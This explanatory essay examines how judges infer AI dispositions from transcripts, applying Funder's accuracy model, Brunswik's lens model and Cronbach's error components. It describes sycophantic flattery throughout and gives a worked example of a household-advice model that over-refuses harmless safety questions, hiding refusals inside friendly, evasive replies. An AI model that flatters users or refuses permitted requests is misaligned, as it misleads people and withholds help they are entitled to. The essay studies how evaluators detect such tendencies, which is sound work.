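# How accurately observers can infer an AI system's dispositions from its transcripts

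## Dispositions, transcripts and judges

People who build, test and use AI systems read records of what a system wrote and did, and form views of its character, for example that it is cautious or that it tells people what they want to hear. These views influence decisions about which systems to release and how closely to watch them. How often the views are right is an empirical question. Psychologists have studied a closely related question, how accurately people judge each other's personalities, since the 1930s, though with a long interruption.

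An evaluator who reads transcripts of twenty conversations in which a model flatters no one might conclude that the model is not sycophantic, meaning that it does not habitually tell users what pleases them at the expense of the truth. The evaluator may be entirely right about those twenty conversations, but the conclusion also covers conversations that haven't happened yet. It implies that if a user shares a weak business plan tomorrow and asks whether investors will love it, the model will point out the weaknesses and stand by its criticism when the user takes offense.

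A model that shows no flattery in twenty conversations may still be disposed to flatter. Perhaps all twenty users wanted help with spreadsheet formulas, which gives a model little occasion to flatter. Perhaps the company running the service told the model to skip compliments, and the next company will not. The evaluator may also have missed less obvious flattery, such as leaving a user's mistake uncorrected. The result could also be due to chance. If a model flatters in one conversation out of ten, the chance of seeing no flattery in twenty independent conversations is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. By the usual 5% standard, twenty conversations without flattery rule out only rates above roughly 14%, and only for conversations of the same kind.

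### Dispositions and what they are not

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. Philosophers' standard example is a fragile glass, which has its fragility even if nobody ever strikes it. More generally, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) states that no actual behavior is ever necessary for an object to have the dispositions it has. On the simplest analysis, an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C came about.

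That formula has two blanks, the behavior and the circumstances that prompt it, and everyday words leave both open. "Fragile" can mean only that something is liable to shatter when struck, or also that it is liable to crack when twisted. Similarly, "sycophantic" can mean "agrees with a false claim when the user states it confidently" or "praises weak work when the user produced it". A model could have either tendency without the other, so an evaluator who writes "not sycophantic" should list the circumstances the claim covers.

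Even with the blanks filled, behavior can hide a disposition or suggest one that is absent. The glass will survive a blow if it is wrapped in packing material, though most people would still call it fragile. Philosophers say that the packing masks the disposition. An instruction never to compliment users could mask sycophancy in the same way. In the opposite case, a person who hates styrofoam will tear a styrofoam dish apart on hearing the sound it makes when struck. The dish would break if struck, but it is not fragile; the person's intervention mimics fragility. Likewise, a model with no tendency to flatter will write gushing prose if a user asks for a gushing retirement toast.

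Some philosophers, including Choi and Gundersen, reject the usual view that a glass in protective packing is still disposed to break when struck. They argue that the packed glass has only the disposition to break when struck without its packing. This distinction matters little for glassware but more for AI systems, where the equivalent of the packing, such as a model's instructions, may be a permanent part of the product. Suppose a model flatters users only when its instructions are removed. Whether it counts as sycophantic depends on whether the question is about the model or the product, and an evaluator has to specify which.

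A trait is a disposition that is fairly stable over time and situations, and on which individuals differ. For people, the most widely used list is the Big Five:

- Openness is an appetite for new ideas and experiences.
- Conscientiousness is the tendency to be organized, dependable and thorough.
- Extraversion shows in sociability, talkativeness and energy.
- Agreeableness is warmth toward others and a preference for cooperating over quarreling.
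- Neuroticism is a proneness to worry and distress, with emotional stability at the other end of the scale.

Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* that researchers have replicated the Big Five personality factors across cultures, and that a person's standing on them usually changes only slowly over a lifetime. It is disputed whether AI systems have anything that stable. The paper's battery for AI systems covers 28 tendencies, including the Big Five, risk aversion, need for power and "ultracrepidarianism", the tendency to answer as if one were an expert when one is not.

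AI researchers often write "propensity" where psychologists and philosophers write "disposition". In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) define propensities as systematic tendencies in a model's behavior, such as sycophancy, and contrast them with capabilities, which are what a system can do. In their example, a system that assigns staff to tasks may be able to find the best allocation but still choose worse ones because it favors one gender or age group.

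In the mathematical model of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, more capability never lowers the chance of success, whereas a propensity can be too weak or too strong for the task. How strong is too strong depends on the situation. Suppose a system has a liking for red and must pick the pot with more money in it. With $100 in the red pot and $101 in the blue one, even a slight liking for red leads to the wrong choice. With $200 in the blue pot, only a strong liking does. A system with a slight liking would therefore fail the first test and pass the second. This is part of why Romero-Alvarado and colleagues distrust single summary rates, which shift with the mix of situations in the test. "No flattery in twenty" is such a rate. It would also fit a model that never praises anything, however good, and that model would not be well balanced.

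A single act is weaker evidence of a disposition than it may seem. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) point out in *Machine Psychometrics* that a model may write that it could be wrong and still be poorly calibrated, meaning that its expressed confidence does not match how often it is right. A model with a humble disposition would show it across many questions, both easy and hard, rather than in one sentence.

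Observers can also mistake a passing state for a disposition. A person can be short-tempered for an afternoon without being an irritable person. A model's behavior can also shift temporarily, because each reply depends on the whole conversation so far. After forty messages in which it and the user praise each other, a model may write more warmly than usual. If the software carries no memory over, that exchange will have no effect on the next conversation.

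A user or company can also tell a model to play a character. Romero and colleagues criticize AI papers for often confusing such a persona with personality. Their example of a persona is a middle-aged CEO of a grocery store who bowls, likes spaghetti and often wears green. They say personality influences how a persona is expressed, so two models given this persona might play it differently. A judge reading a role-play transcript therefore sees a mixture of the assigned persona and the model's own personality.

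To attribute a disposition such as sycophancy to a model is to predict what it will write under certain conditions, and the prediction can be right or wrong whether or not the model is conscious. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin base their whole approach on separating claims about behavior from claims about consciousness. They warn against dismissing regular patterns of behavior because a machine produced them, and against inferring a humanlike mind from fluent text alone. They treat sycophancy as a measurable tendency to put agreement with the user above tracking the truth, under conditions that a tester can specify.

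### How a model becomes an agent, and what the transcript keeps

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, after which it can continue a document in almost any voice. They then train it further on example conversations and on scores that people or other models give to its replies. This second stage turns the model into a helpful assistant, but it can also produce unwanted tendencies, such as flattery if the raters prefer replies that agree with them.

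The company offering an AI service usually gives the assistant standing instructions that set its task, tone and limits, and the user often cannot see them. To make the model an agent, developers also connect it to tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A model's harness is the software, tools and standing instructions through which it acts. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, stresses that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. The same model may act differently in a different harness, so a judge who has seen it in only one has no direct evidence of how it acts in another.

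Transcripts also depend on chance. The software typically draws each token at random, according to the model's probabilities, so the same opening message can lead to different conversations. Anthropic calls each attempt at a task a trial and recommends running several. An agent that succeeds in 75% of trials will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³).

A *transcript* is the record of one conversation or task: the system's messages, its actions and, where the developer shows it, its written reasoning. The *target* is the person or AI system being judged. The *judge* rates the target and can be a person or a language model (a *model judge*). Model judges matter more as transcripts get longer, and transcripts are getting longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes substantial progress on agents that carry out multi-step tasks with less human oversight.

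Even a complete transcript can omit information the judge needs. An agent may end by saying that it has booked a flight, but only the airline's database shows whether the reservation exists. Anthropic's guide therefore treats the outcome separately from the transcript. A transcript also omits the other replies that random sampling could have produced and the computation inside the network. Outside judges sometimes receive copies without the model's standing instructions, and then they cannot distinguish the model's own tendencies from what it was told to do.

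Judges still have to interpret what a transcript records. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5, working on a test problem about booking a flight, found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written but got the customer a better result. One judge could take that transcript as evidence that the model is resourceful in helping users, and another as evidence that it is lax about rules. Judges can't tell from a single transcript which interpretation would be right in the next case.

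### Three kinds of evidence

Psychologists who study personality face the same shortage of direct access. In the words of the psychologist David Funder, "there are only clues, and clues are always ambiguous." His textbook chapter, W. W. Norton's *Personality Data*, sorts the clues by where they come from. Three kinds carry over readily to AI systems. (The fourth is life outcomes, such as income or a tidy bedroom.)

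Self-report means asking the target about itself. It is easy to collect, and for people it has an advantage, since nobody else is present in every situation of a person's life or has access to that person's intentions. However, people also slightly distort the truth about themselves and overlook traits that are constant in them. A language model can answer the same questions in seconds, but it is unclear whether its answers rest on anything like the access that people have to themselves.

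Informant reports come from people who know the target well. A college roommate has seen hundreds of behaviors in dozens of settings and can allow for context. The roommate would judge screaming at someone who bumped into you in an elevator differently from screaming at someone who rammed your car on purpose. But most acquaintances see only one part of a person's life. A programmer who has worked with a model every day for a year is also an informant, who can report a lot about how it handles code but perhaps nothing about how it treats a lonely teenager.

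Recorded behavior is what the target did, observed as directly as possible, and it includes transcripts. A fairly close precedent for transcripts is the electronically activated recorder, a device that research participants carry with them. In one study it recorded 30 seconds of sound every 12.5 minutes, and research assistants later noted what the wearer was doing in each clip. Such samples capture ordinary conduct well but rarely capture a tendency that appears only in unusual situations. Psychologists therefore also stage events in the laboratory, such as smoke pouring under a door, and time how long a participant takes to go for help.

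Behavior needs interpretation, even though it looks like the most objective of the three. The W. W. Norton chapter points out that researchers know long phone calls are a sign of extraversion only because they compared phone records with what the callers and their friends reported. Similarly, the evaluator with twenty transcripts can treat the absence of compliments as a sign of honesty only if someone has already shown that the two are correlated.

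### How to read a correlation

Psychologists usually express how well two such measures agree as a correlation, written *r*, which describes how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together across the same targets. A value of 1 means the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 means they have no linear relation, and −1 means they lie exactly on a falling straight line.

Most correlations in this field are well below 1, and they are easier to understand as counts. *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, another chapter of Funder's W. W. Norton textbook, illustrates *r* = .30 with 200 imaginary people. Half describe themselves as high on a trait and half as low, and strangers also rate half of them high and half low.

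| | Describes self as high | Describes self as low |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers rate high | 65 | 35 |
| Strangers rate low | 35 | 65 |

Guessing would put 50 in every cell. The 65 comes from adding half of *r* to one half (0.50 + 0.15). If the self-descriptions are accurate, the strangers are right about twice as often as they are wrong. Real strangers can do this well on little evidence. In an early study, undergraduates sat together in small groups for 15 minutes without talking, and their ratings of each other correlated above .30 on extraversion, conscientiousness and openness.

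The conversion assumes that high and low are equally common, which may be far from true for the dispositions that most worry AI evaluators. If 50 of 1,000 systems are deceptive and a judge flags 50, again with *r* = .30, only about 17 of the flags are correct. That is about one in three, compared with two in three for the strangers' judgments at the same *r*.

### From errors to accuracy

Research on who judges personality well was active from the 1930s until about 1955, then nearly stopped for thirty years. The W. W. Norton chapter on accuracy gives several reasons. Early studies found that someone who judged well with one trait or in one context often did poorly elsewhere, and their statistical methods were inadequate. A more serious problem was that nobody could say what would make a judgment right. Some psychologists concluded that if one person finds a colleague arrogant and another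 does not, there is no way to determine who is right, because any check on a judgment would only be one more person's opinion.

Errors were easier to study than accuracy because an experimenter can set up a situation with a known right answer and record how judges depart from it. Social psychologists documented many such errors. The best known is attributing behavior to a person's character when circumstances caused it. Anyone who reads a transcript without the AI system's standing instructions can make the same mistake. But these errors don't show how often people judge correctly, just as optical illusions reveal a good deal about how vision works without showing that people usually see poorly.

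Interest in accuracy revived in the mid-1980s. Funder answered the skeptics by arguing that a judgment can be checked, though not infallibly, by gathering all the relevant evidence and deciding as well as it allows. Researchers could then study how accuracy depends on the judge, the target, the trait and the information available. Funder's model describes four steps from a trait to a correct judgment. A judge who reasons flawlessly at the last step will still go wrong if the target never did anything revealing.

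## Four steps from a disposition to a correct judgment

Funder published his four-step model, the Realistic Accuracy Model, in 1995. It is called "realistic" because it assumes that personality traits are real attributes of people. W. W. Norton's chapter on accuracy illustrates the steps with courage, which most people rarely have occasion to show.

1. *Relevance*: the target does something diagnostic of the trait. A passer-by sees a burning building, runs in and saves the family inside.
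2. *Availability*: the judge is in a position to observe it. Somebody next door may be doing something very brave right now, but a neighbor who can't see it learns nothing from it.
3. *Detection*: the judge notices. An onlooker who broke their glasses in the excitement may miss the rescue.
4. *Utilization*: the judge interprets the behavior correctly, and concludes that the rescuer is courageous.

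A correct judgment based on the target's behavior requires all four steps. If one fails, the judge may still be right by luck, or because most people have the trait, but not because of anything the target did. Letzring (2019), in *The Realistic Accuracy Model*, therefore treats each step as necessary and accuracy as the product of the four.

Suppose, for illustration, that each step succeeds 70% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded. The whole chain then succeeds about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Perfect utilization, meaning that the judge interprets everything correctly, would raise the total only to 34%. If the target does something diagnostic in only one case out of ten and the other steps stay at 70%, the total is about 3%, and perfect utilization raises it to about 5%. Yet most efforts to improve people's judgments of personality have tried to improve their reasoning, which helps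 only with utilization.

The steps also help to distinguish "the target lacks this trait" from "there is no evidence either way". *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (Gjurković, 2025) turns Funder's steps into a program that rates people from their Reddit comments. The program starts with statements known to be relevant to a trait, many of them from personality questionnaires, then finds comments with a similar meaning and combines the matches into a score. If it finds too few matches, it can leave the trait unrated. A person's comments might support an estimate of openness but not of neuroticism. An evaluator with twenty transcripts about spreadsheet formulas could decline to rate sycophancy for the same reason.

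### Judge, target, trait and information

Funder's research group, the Riverside Accuracy Project, studies four moderators, or factors that make an accurate judgment more or less likely. Each affects particular steps.

- A good judge is skilled at detection and utilization.
- A good target acts in keeping with their personality (relevance) and does so in a wide range of situations (availability).
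- A good trait shows in many contexts (availability) and is easy to see (detection), as talkativeness is.
- Good information, such as long acquaintance in varied settings, gives the judge more behavior to observe (availability) and a better chance of noticing patterns in it (detection).

Judges can also limit the evidence they see by changing how others behave around them. The W. W. Norton chapter describes how people avoid certain topics around someone touchy, and how employees hide mistakes from a boss who blows up at bad news. Both the touchy person and the boss end up knowing less about the people around them, however well they reason. Similarly, a user who begins every conversation by demanding brutal honesty will rarely find out whether the model flatters users who don't.

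Differences between targets can affect accuracy more than differences between judges. In a study with 380 participants, the psychologists Lauren Human and Jeremy Biesanz estimated that the spread in accuracy was 0.20 among targets and 0.04 among judges. Some people were much easier to read than others, while most judges were about equally good at reading them.

People who are easy to judge behave coherently. Acquaintances who know them from separate settings describe much the same person, and their past behavior predicts their future behavior well. Even new acquaintances can judge them fairly well on qualities that are usually hard to observe, such as staying calm in tense situations. Coherent people keep what is distinctive about them as situations change, though they need not act the same way everywhere.

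For an AI system, the equivalent would be a pattern of behavior that holds across users, harnesses and wordings of the same request. A model that writes formally in a legal research tool and casually in a chat app could still be a good target if, in both places, it admits its mistakes more readily than other models do. A poor target might praise every essay in the chat app and pick apart every program in a code editor. Two evaluators who each saw only one of these settings would describe it differently, and both could be right about what they saw. A good target can also behave badly. For example, a model that flatters everyone all the time is very easy to judge.

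Good judges need good targets to show their skill. *Reassessing the good judge of personality* (2018) found in four large samples that people identified as good judges formed more accurate impressions when they were judging good targets. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps would produce this pattern. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a strong judge completes the last two steps 81% of the time and a weak judge 36%. If the target and the setting supply usable evidence 81% of the time, the two judges succeed in about 66% and 29% of cases. If they supply it only 9% of the time, the figures fall to about 7% and 3%. An evaluator who compares several model judges on a system that is hard to read may therefore conclude that they are equally good, when they would differ a lot on an easier one.

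### The lens model

Funder's steps describe a single judgment. To measure how well a judge does across many targets, and where accuracy is lost, psychologists often use Egon Brunswik's older lens model. Brunswik studied visual perception and wanted to know how people judge properties such as size and distance from indirect signs alone. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) traces the basic idea to his colleague Fritz Heider and credits Brunswik with making it quantitative.

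In the model, the judge infers a fact from a set of cues, which stand between the two like a lens. The criterion is that fact as an independent measure records it. Each cue's actual association with the criterion is called its cue validity (Brunswik's term was "ecological validity"). The judge gives each cue some weight, which may not match its validity. No cue is fully reliable, because the same behavior can have several causes and the same cause can lead to different behavior.

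Kenneth Hammond first applied the model to clinical judgments in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to Rorschach inkblots. The median correlation between a psychologist's estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47.

The lens model equation, which psychologists worked out in 1964, splits such a correlation into parts:

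achievement = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

- *Achievement* is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the criterion across all the targets.
- *Re*, environmental predictability, is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the criterion. It is a property of the evidence and doesn't depend on the judge.
- *Rs*, consistency, is how well a weighted sum of the same cues predicts the judge's ratings. A judge who weighs the same evidence differently from one target to the next will have a low Rs.
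- *G*, matching, is the correlation between the predictions of those two sums. It is high when the judge relies on the cues that deserve it.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is above zero if, for example, the judge picks up something informative that the researcher did not list as a cue.

The equation follows from fitting two regressions to the same cues. One splits the criterion into a part that the cues predict and a remainder, and the other splits the judge's ratings in the same way. If all scores have a standard deviation of 1, the predicted parts have standard deviations of Re and Rs, and the remainders have standard deviations of √(1 − Re²) and √(1 − Rs²). Neither remainder correlates with any of the cues, so neither can correlate with a predicted part. Agreement between the ratings and the criterion can therefore come only from the correlation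 between the two predicted parts, which gives the first term, and the correlation between the two remainders, which gives the second.

Suppose a judge rates 100 AI systems for sycophancy from their transcripts. The researcher counts three cues: compliments, answers the system changed after a user objected, and user errors it left uncorrected. The best weighted sum of these cues correlates 0.6 with a separate measure of sycophancy, so Re = 0.6. The judge gives compliments too much weight and changed answers too little, so G = 0.7. The judge also applies these weights somewhat inconsistently, so Rs = 0.8. If C = 0, achievement is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.34. If high and low sycophancy are equally common, the judge would classify about 67 of the 100 systems correctly.

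In the same equation, perfect consistency would raise achievement to 0.42, and perfect weights would raise it to 0.48. Both together would raise it to 0.6, the most a weighted sum of these three cues can achieve. A judge who also noticed something useful beyond these cues could do better. If C were 0.3 and the other values stayed at their original levels, the second term would add 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 0.14, raising achievement to 0.48.

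### What lens studies found about human judges

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2008) pools about fifty years of this research, covering 249 judgment tasks from 86 papers. It found that people on average reach fairly high achievement, and that they do their part of the task about equally well whether the evidence is noisy or predictable. The working-paper version (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), which analyzed 259 tasks from 78 papers, reports a mean achievement of 0.55. In that analysis, matching averaged 0.81, predictability 0.79 and consistency 0.80, while C averaged only 0.05.

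Judges usually lost more accuracy by applying their weights inconsistently than they gained from knowledge that a simple weighted sum leaves out. A formula that applied a judge's own weights the same way every time would have an expected achievement of G × Re. That figure averaged 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the judges themselves.

After adjusting for differences between tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts applied their weights more consistently than novices but didn't choose better weights, and their overall achievement was no higher. Feedback on how the cues relate to the criterion helped judges, but Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that simply giving judges the right answer after each case improved their performance. For someone training transcript readers, this suggests explaining which behaviors are informative rather than only marking each rating right or wrong.

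An average of 0.55 is probably too optimistic for people who read transcripts. Most of the tasks took place in laboratories, and most offered only two or three cues, while a transcript contains a great many. Matching fell from 0.88 to 0.71 when there were more than three cues. Most of the tasks also let judges practice over repeated trials, whereas an evaluator may never learn whether a verdict on a model was right. In tasks without repeated trials, mean achievement was 0.44. More encouragingly, in tasks with more than three cues, judges who had to find the cues themselves, as transcript readers do, reached 0.62, compared with 0.46 for judges who were given the cues, though the 0.62 comes from only 27 tasks.

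Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, left out studies with feedback or practice, because people making everyday judgments often get neither. Across 49 tasks, achievement averaged 0.39. It was lowest, at 0.22, in psychology, where the tasks included predicting violence by psychiatric patients and estimating intelligence from videotapes. The cues were reasonably informative, with a predictability of 0.68, but matching was only 0.38, so much of the loss came from relying on the wrong cues. The matching figure is based on only nine tasks, but they are among the most similar to judging character from a transcript.

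Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026) object in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* that the equation gives each judge one fixed set of weights and so cannot show when the judge changes them. If an evaluator realizes after fifty transcripts that compliments mean little and starts to ignore them, the evaluator will look inconsistent in the analysis even though the later ratings are better.

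### Where the two models differ

Funder's model and the lens model divide the same process in different places. For some common failures, the table shows the step in Funder's model where each occurs and the term in the lens model equation that it would lower.

| What goes wrong | Funder's step | Term in the equation |
|---|---|---|
| The targets do nothing diagnostic | Relevance | Re |
| The judge's copies omit the diagnostic behavior | Availability | Re |
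| The judge always overlooks a valid cue | Detection | G |
| The judge sometimes overlooks it | Detection | Rs |
| The judge always misinterprets it | Utilization | G |
| The judge interprets it differently from case to case | Utilization | Rs |

A low Re shows that the evidence is poor, but not why. The systems may never have faced a revealing situation, which calls for new conversations, or the software may have failed to save the revealing parts, which calls for better records. Funder's first two steps distinguish these problems. His last two steps distinguish a judge who never noticed a cue from one who noticed it and thought it meant nothing, whereas in the equation both judges give the cue no weight.

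The lens model separates two problems that both count as poor utilization, the last step in Funder's model. A judge who gives cues the wrong weights needs to learn which cues matter, while a judge who applies sound weights inconsistently needs a different remedy, such as rating each transcript several times and averaging the results.

Anyone can apply Funder's steps to a single judgment, but there is no standard way to quantify each step. The equation gives numbers, but only if the researcher has a list of cues, ratings of many targets, and a trustworthy criterion for each target. For dispositions such as deceptiveness in AI systems, that criterion may be the hardest of these to get.

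### Over-refusal, step by step

Over-refusal is a model's tendency to turn down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Suppose a household-advice app runs on a model that over-refuses. When a parent asks which cleaning products are dangerous to store together, the model usually avoids answering. An evaluator has 200 transcripts from the app and wants to know whether the model over-refuses.

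*Relevance.* The tendency can show only if someone makes a harmless request that sounds dangerous. If all 200 conversations are about stains and recipes, the model will answer every question, and so would a model without the tendency. Reading the conversations more carefully won't reveal the tendency, so the evaluator has to send the model some harmless requests that sound dangerous.

*Availability.* Perhaps parents did ask about cleaning products and the model refused, but the app's software passed each refused question to a second model and saved only that model's answer. The evaluator then reads 200 helpful replies, some of them from the second model.

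*Detection.* Even with a complete record, an evaluator may miss a refusal that the model doesn't state outright. The model might write four friendly paragraphs about gloves, ventilation and reading labels without naming the products that are dangerous together. Searching the transcripts for "I can't help with that" will miss this reply, and a tired reader may mistake it for an answer because it is long.

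*Utilization.* An evaluator who notices that the parent never got an answer must still decide what that shows about the model. Because the question was about poisonous fumes, the evaluator may attribute the reply to sensible caution and rate the model as careful. That would be a mistake, because product labels often carry the same warning and a direct answer would have made the parent's home safer.

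## What counts as an accurate judgment

In the over-refusal example, we know the evaluator's verdict of "careful" was wrong because we were told what the model was like. With a real system, a researcher has to compare the judgment with a criterion, which is an independent measure of the disposition, before calling it accurate. Five kinds of criterion are available, and a false judgment can meet any of them: agreement among judges, agreement with the target's description of itself, the target's later behavior, the success of decisions based on the judgment, and a disposition that the researchers put into the target themselves.

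### Agreement among judges

Consensus, meaning agreement among judges about the same target, is the easiest criterion to use because it requires only a second judge. It fails when a misleading cue fools all the judges in the same way. For example, ten evaluators who read the friendly reply that never names the dangerous cleaning products may all mistake the omission for sensible caution, in which case the other nine opinions add nothing to the first.

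Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far model judges share their mistakes. Each judge picked the better of two replies, and the researchers had trusted answers to check against. The main group was five open-weight models, each with two styles of prompt, which made ten judges. Their errors correlated 0.21 on average. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

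effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

The ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger judges, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped, since their errors correlated about as strongly as those of judges from a single company.

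The majority vote of those three judges was still right on 93% of pairs, so agreement among good judges is decent evidence, but it can't expose the mistakes they share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar pattern for judges that score text against a rubric. They agreed with each other more than with the reference labels, and errors correlated even between two different kinds of judge. Neither study covered judgments of character, where judges could share more or fewer errors.

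The psychologist David Kenny's social relations model shows what a set of ratings contains besides consensus. It splits each rating into parts:

rating = overall mean + judge effect + target effect + relationship effect + random error

In a hypothetical study, several evaluators rate several models for flattery on a seven-point scale, and the overall mean is 4. One evaluator rates every model about a point higher than the other evaluators do, a judge effect of +1. One model is rated half a point higher than the others on average, a target effect of +0.5. Adding both effects to the mean gives an expected rating of 5.5 for this evaluator and model. If the actual rating is 7, the remaining 1.5 points are the relationship effect plus random error, which can only be separated with repeated ratings of the same pair. The analysis also requires several judges per target and several targets per judge.

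In Kenny's model, consensus is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from target effects. The meaning of the relationship effect depends on what the judges saw. If they all read the same transcripts, the extra 1.5 points reflect how one evaluator interprets one model. If each evaluator chatted with the models separately, the model may really have flattered that evaluator more. Kenny has argued that consensus is neither necessary nor sufficient for accuracy. A model that adapts its tone to every user could produce little consensus even if every judge was right about their own conversation. In the cleaning-products case, consensus would be high but every judge would be wrong.

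### The target's own account and its later behavior

Self-other agreement is how closely a target's description of itself matches other people's ratings of it. Psychologists have relied on it heavily, and it works acceptably for traits that people have no strong reason to misreport. The classic hard case is an arrogant person who sincerely claims to be modest, because the judges who disagree with that person are right.

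The difficulty is greater for a language model because training also shapes how it describes itself. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that models' answers about their own sycophancy matched their behavior when the questions and the task were in the same session. The match disappeared in separate sessions, although it held for a measure of honesty. A judge who agreed with a model's same-session answers about sycophancy would therefore have been right about its behavior in that session, but not much beyond it.

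Later behavior is the criterion closest to the disposition itself. An evaluator who calls a model sycophantic can predict how it will respond when a user defends a false claim, then count how often the prediction holds in a hundred new conversations. Some true judgments will fail this test because a new instruction can mask the disposition. A judge who knows nothing about the model can also pass. If a model deletes a user's files in one task out of 1,000, a judge who always predicts that the files will survive is right 99.9% of the time. A prediction therefore has to be more accurate than the one an informed person would make about any model of this type.

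### Knowing the typical assistant

People can arrive at a correct answer in several ways. The book chapter *Accuracy* gives the example of a man who correctly predicts sunshine. He may be optimistic about everything, always expect good weather, or have consulted the best meteorological tools. Only in the last case would it be worth asking him for tomorrow's forecast.

Lee Cronbach showed in the 1950s that the usual accuracy scores lumped such things together. Consider a judge who believes that AI assistants are polite, careful and not very funny, and who gives every assistant the same three ratings. The numbers here are invented, on a seven-point scale:

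| | Polite | Careful | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A, criterion | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Assistant B, criterion | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Assistant C, criterion | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Judge's rating of each assistant | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The judge cannot tell any two assistants apart and could have given these ratings without reading a transcript. Even so, no rating is more than a point from the criterion, and the ratings correlate 0.92 with the criterion across all nine pairs.

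Cronbach split the average squared error into four components in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"* (1954), a technical report that preceded his well-known 1955 article. Each component is an error, so smaller is better.

- *Elevation* is the gap between the judge's average rating and the average criterion score. A judge who likes the top of the scale loses points here.
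- *Differential elevation* is error about which targets score higher or lower overall, across all the traits.
- *Stereotype accuracy* is error about which traits tend to be high or low among targets in general.
- *Differential accuracy* is error about which targets are high on a particular trait, after subtracting the other three components.

The split works because each rating error is the sum of four such differences. Squaring that sum and averaging over all targets and traits eliminates the cross-products, since deviations from a mean add up to zero. In the table above, the average squared error is 0.67. Elevation and stereotype accuracy contribute nothing to it, while differential elevation contributes 0.22 and differential accuracy 0.44, so all of the judge's error is about differences between assistants.

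Cronbach illustrated the method with eight job candidates who interviewed each other and then predicted each other's answers to questions about the interview. Their predictions of the typical answers correlated about 0.71 with the real ones, but their correlations for differences between individuals were generally low. He pointed out that eight people are far too few for a general conclusion. He also cited an experiment by Lorge and Diamond in which judges estimated how many people would pass various test items. Telling the worst judges how difficult a few items were raised their average correlation from 0.56 to 0.73, the best judges' starting level, by teaching them a norm rather than how to read people.

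It also follows from Cronbach's algebra that trying to tell targets apart can make a judge's score worse. For one trait, and leaving aside errors in the average, the squared error is

s² + t² − 2rst

where *t* is the true spread (standard deviation) among the targets, *s* is the spread of the judge's ratings, and *r* is the correlation between the two. Set *t* to 1 and *r* to 0.40, which would be respectable. A judge whose ratings are as spread out as the truth has an error of 1.20. A judge who rates everyone the same has an error of 1.00. The error is smallest, at 0.84, when the judge spreads the ratings only 0.40 as widely as the truth. Cronbach's advice to teachers was accordingly to treat pupils much alike unless they had dependable information about the differences.

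An evaluator who ranks judges by average error could therefore pick the one who doesn't distinguish between systems. To avoid this, the evaluator can correlate each judge's ratings with the criterion across systems, one trait at a time. For the judge in the table, this correlation is undefined because the ratings don't vary. That judge knows enough to say whether a new assistant will probably be polite to customers, but not enough to help anyone choose between two assistants.

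### Whether the judgment helps

A judgment is accurate by a pragmatic criterion if people or systems that act on it do better than they would without it. Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* with AI agents that judged their partners' warmth (such as trustworthiness) and competence (such as reliability).

The first experiment used two games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player is tempted to exploit the other although both gain from cooperating. In the Stag Hunt, a player can take a safe reward or try for a larger one that requires both players. The partner was a script with a set probability of choosing the cooperative move and a set probability of carrying out a move successfully, so the researchers knew its true tendencies exactly. The agent, a small model called Qwen3-8B, played 50 rounds in each of 25 runs per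 setup. In one condition, it rated the partner on eight traits from 1 to 7 and noted its evidence before choosing a move. In the other, it reasoned step by step about the same history without rating the partner.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma, no ratings | With ratings | Stag Hunt, no ratings | With ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging competence (F1) | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Judging cooperativeness (F1) | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
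| Choosing the best move (F1) | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Deviation from the optimal payoff | 135% | 78% | 65% | 15% |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false alarms and misses. In the Stag Hunt, judgments of cooperativeness and choices of move improved together, while judgments of competence hardly changed. Better judgment of the partner's intentions may have led to better play, but the ratings might also have helped just by making the agent think about its partner.

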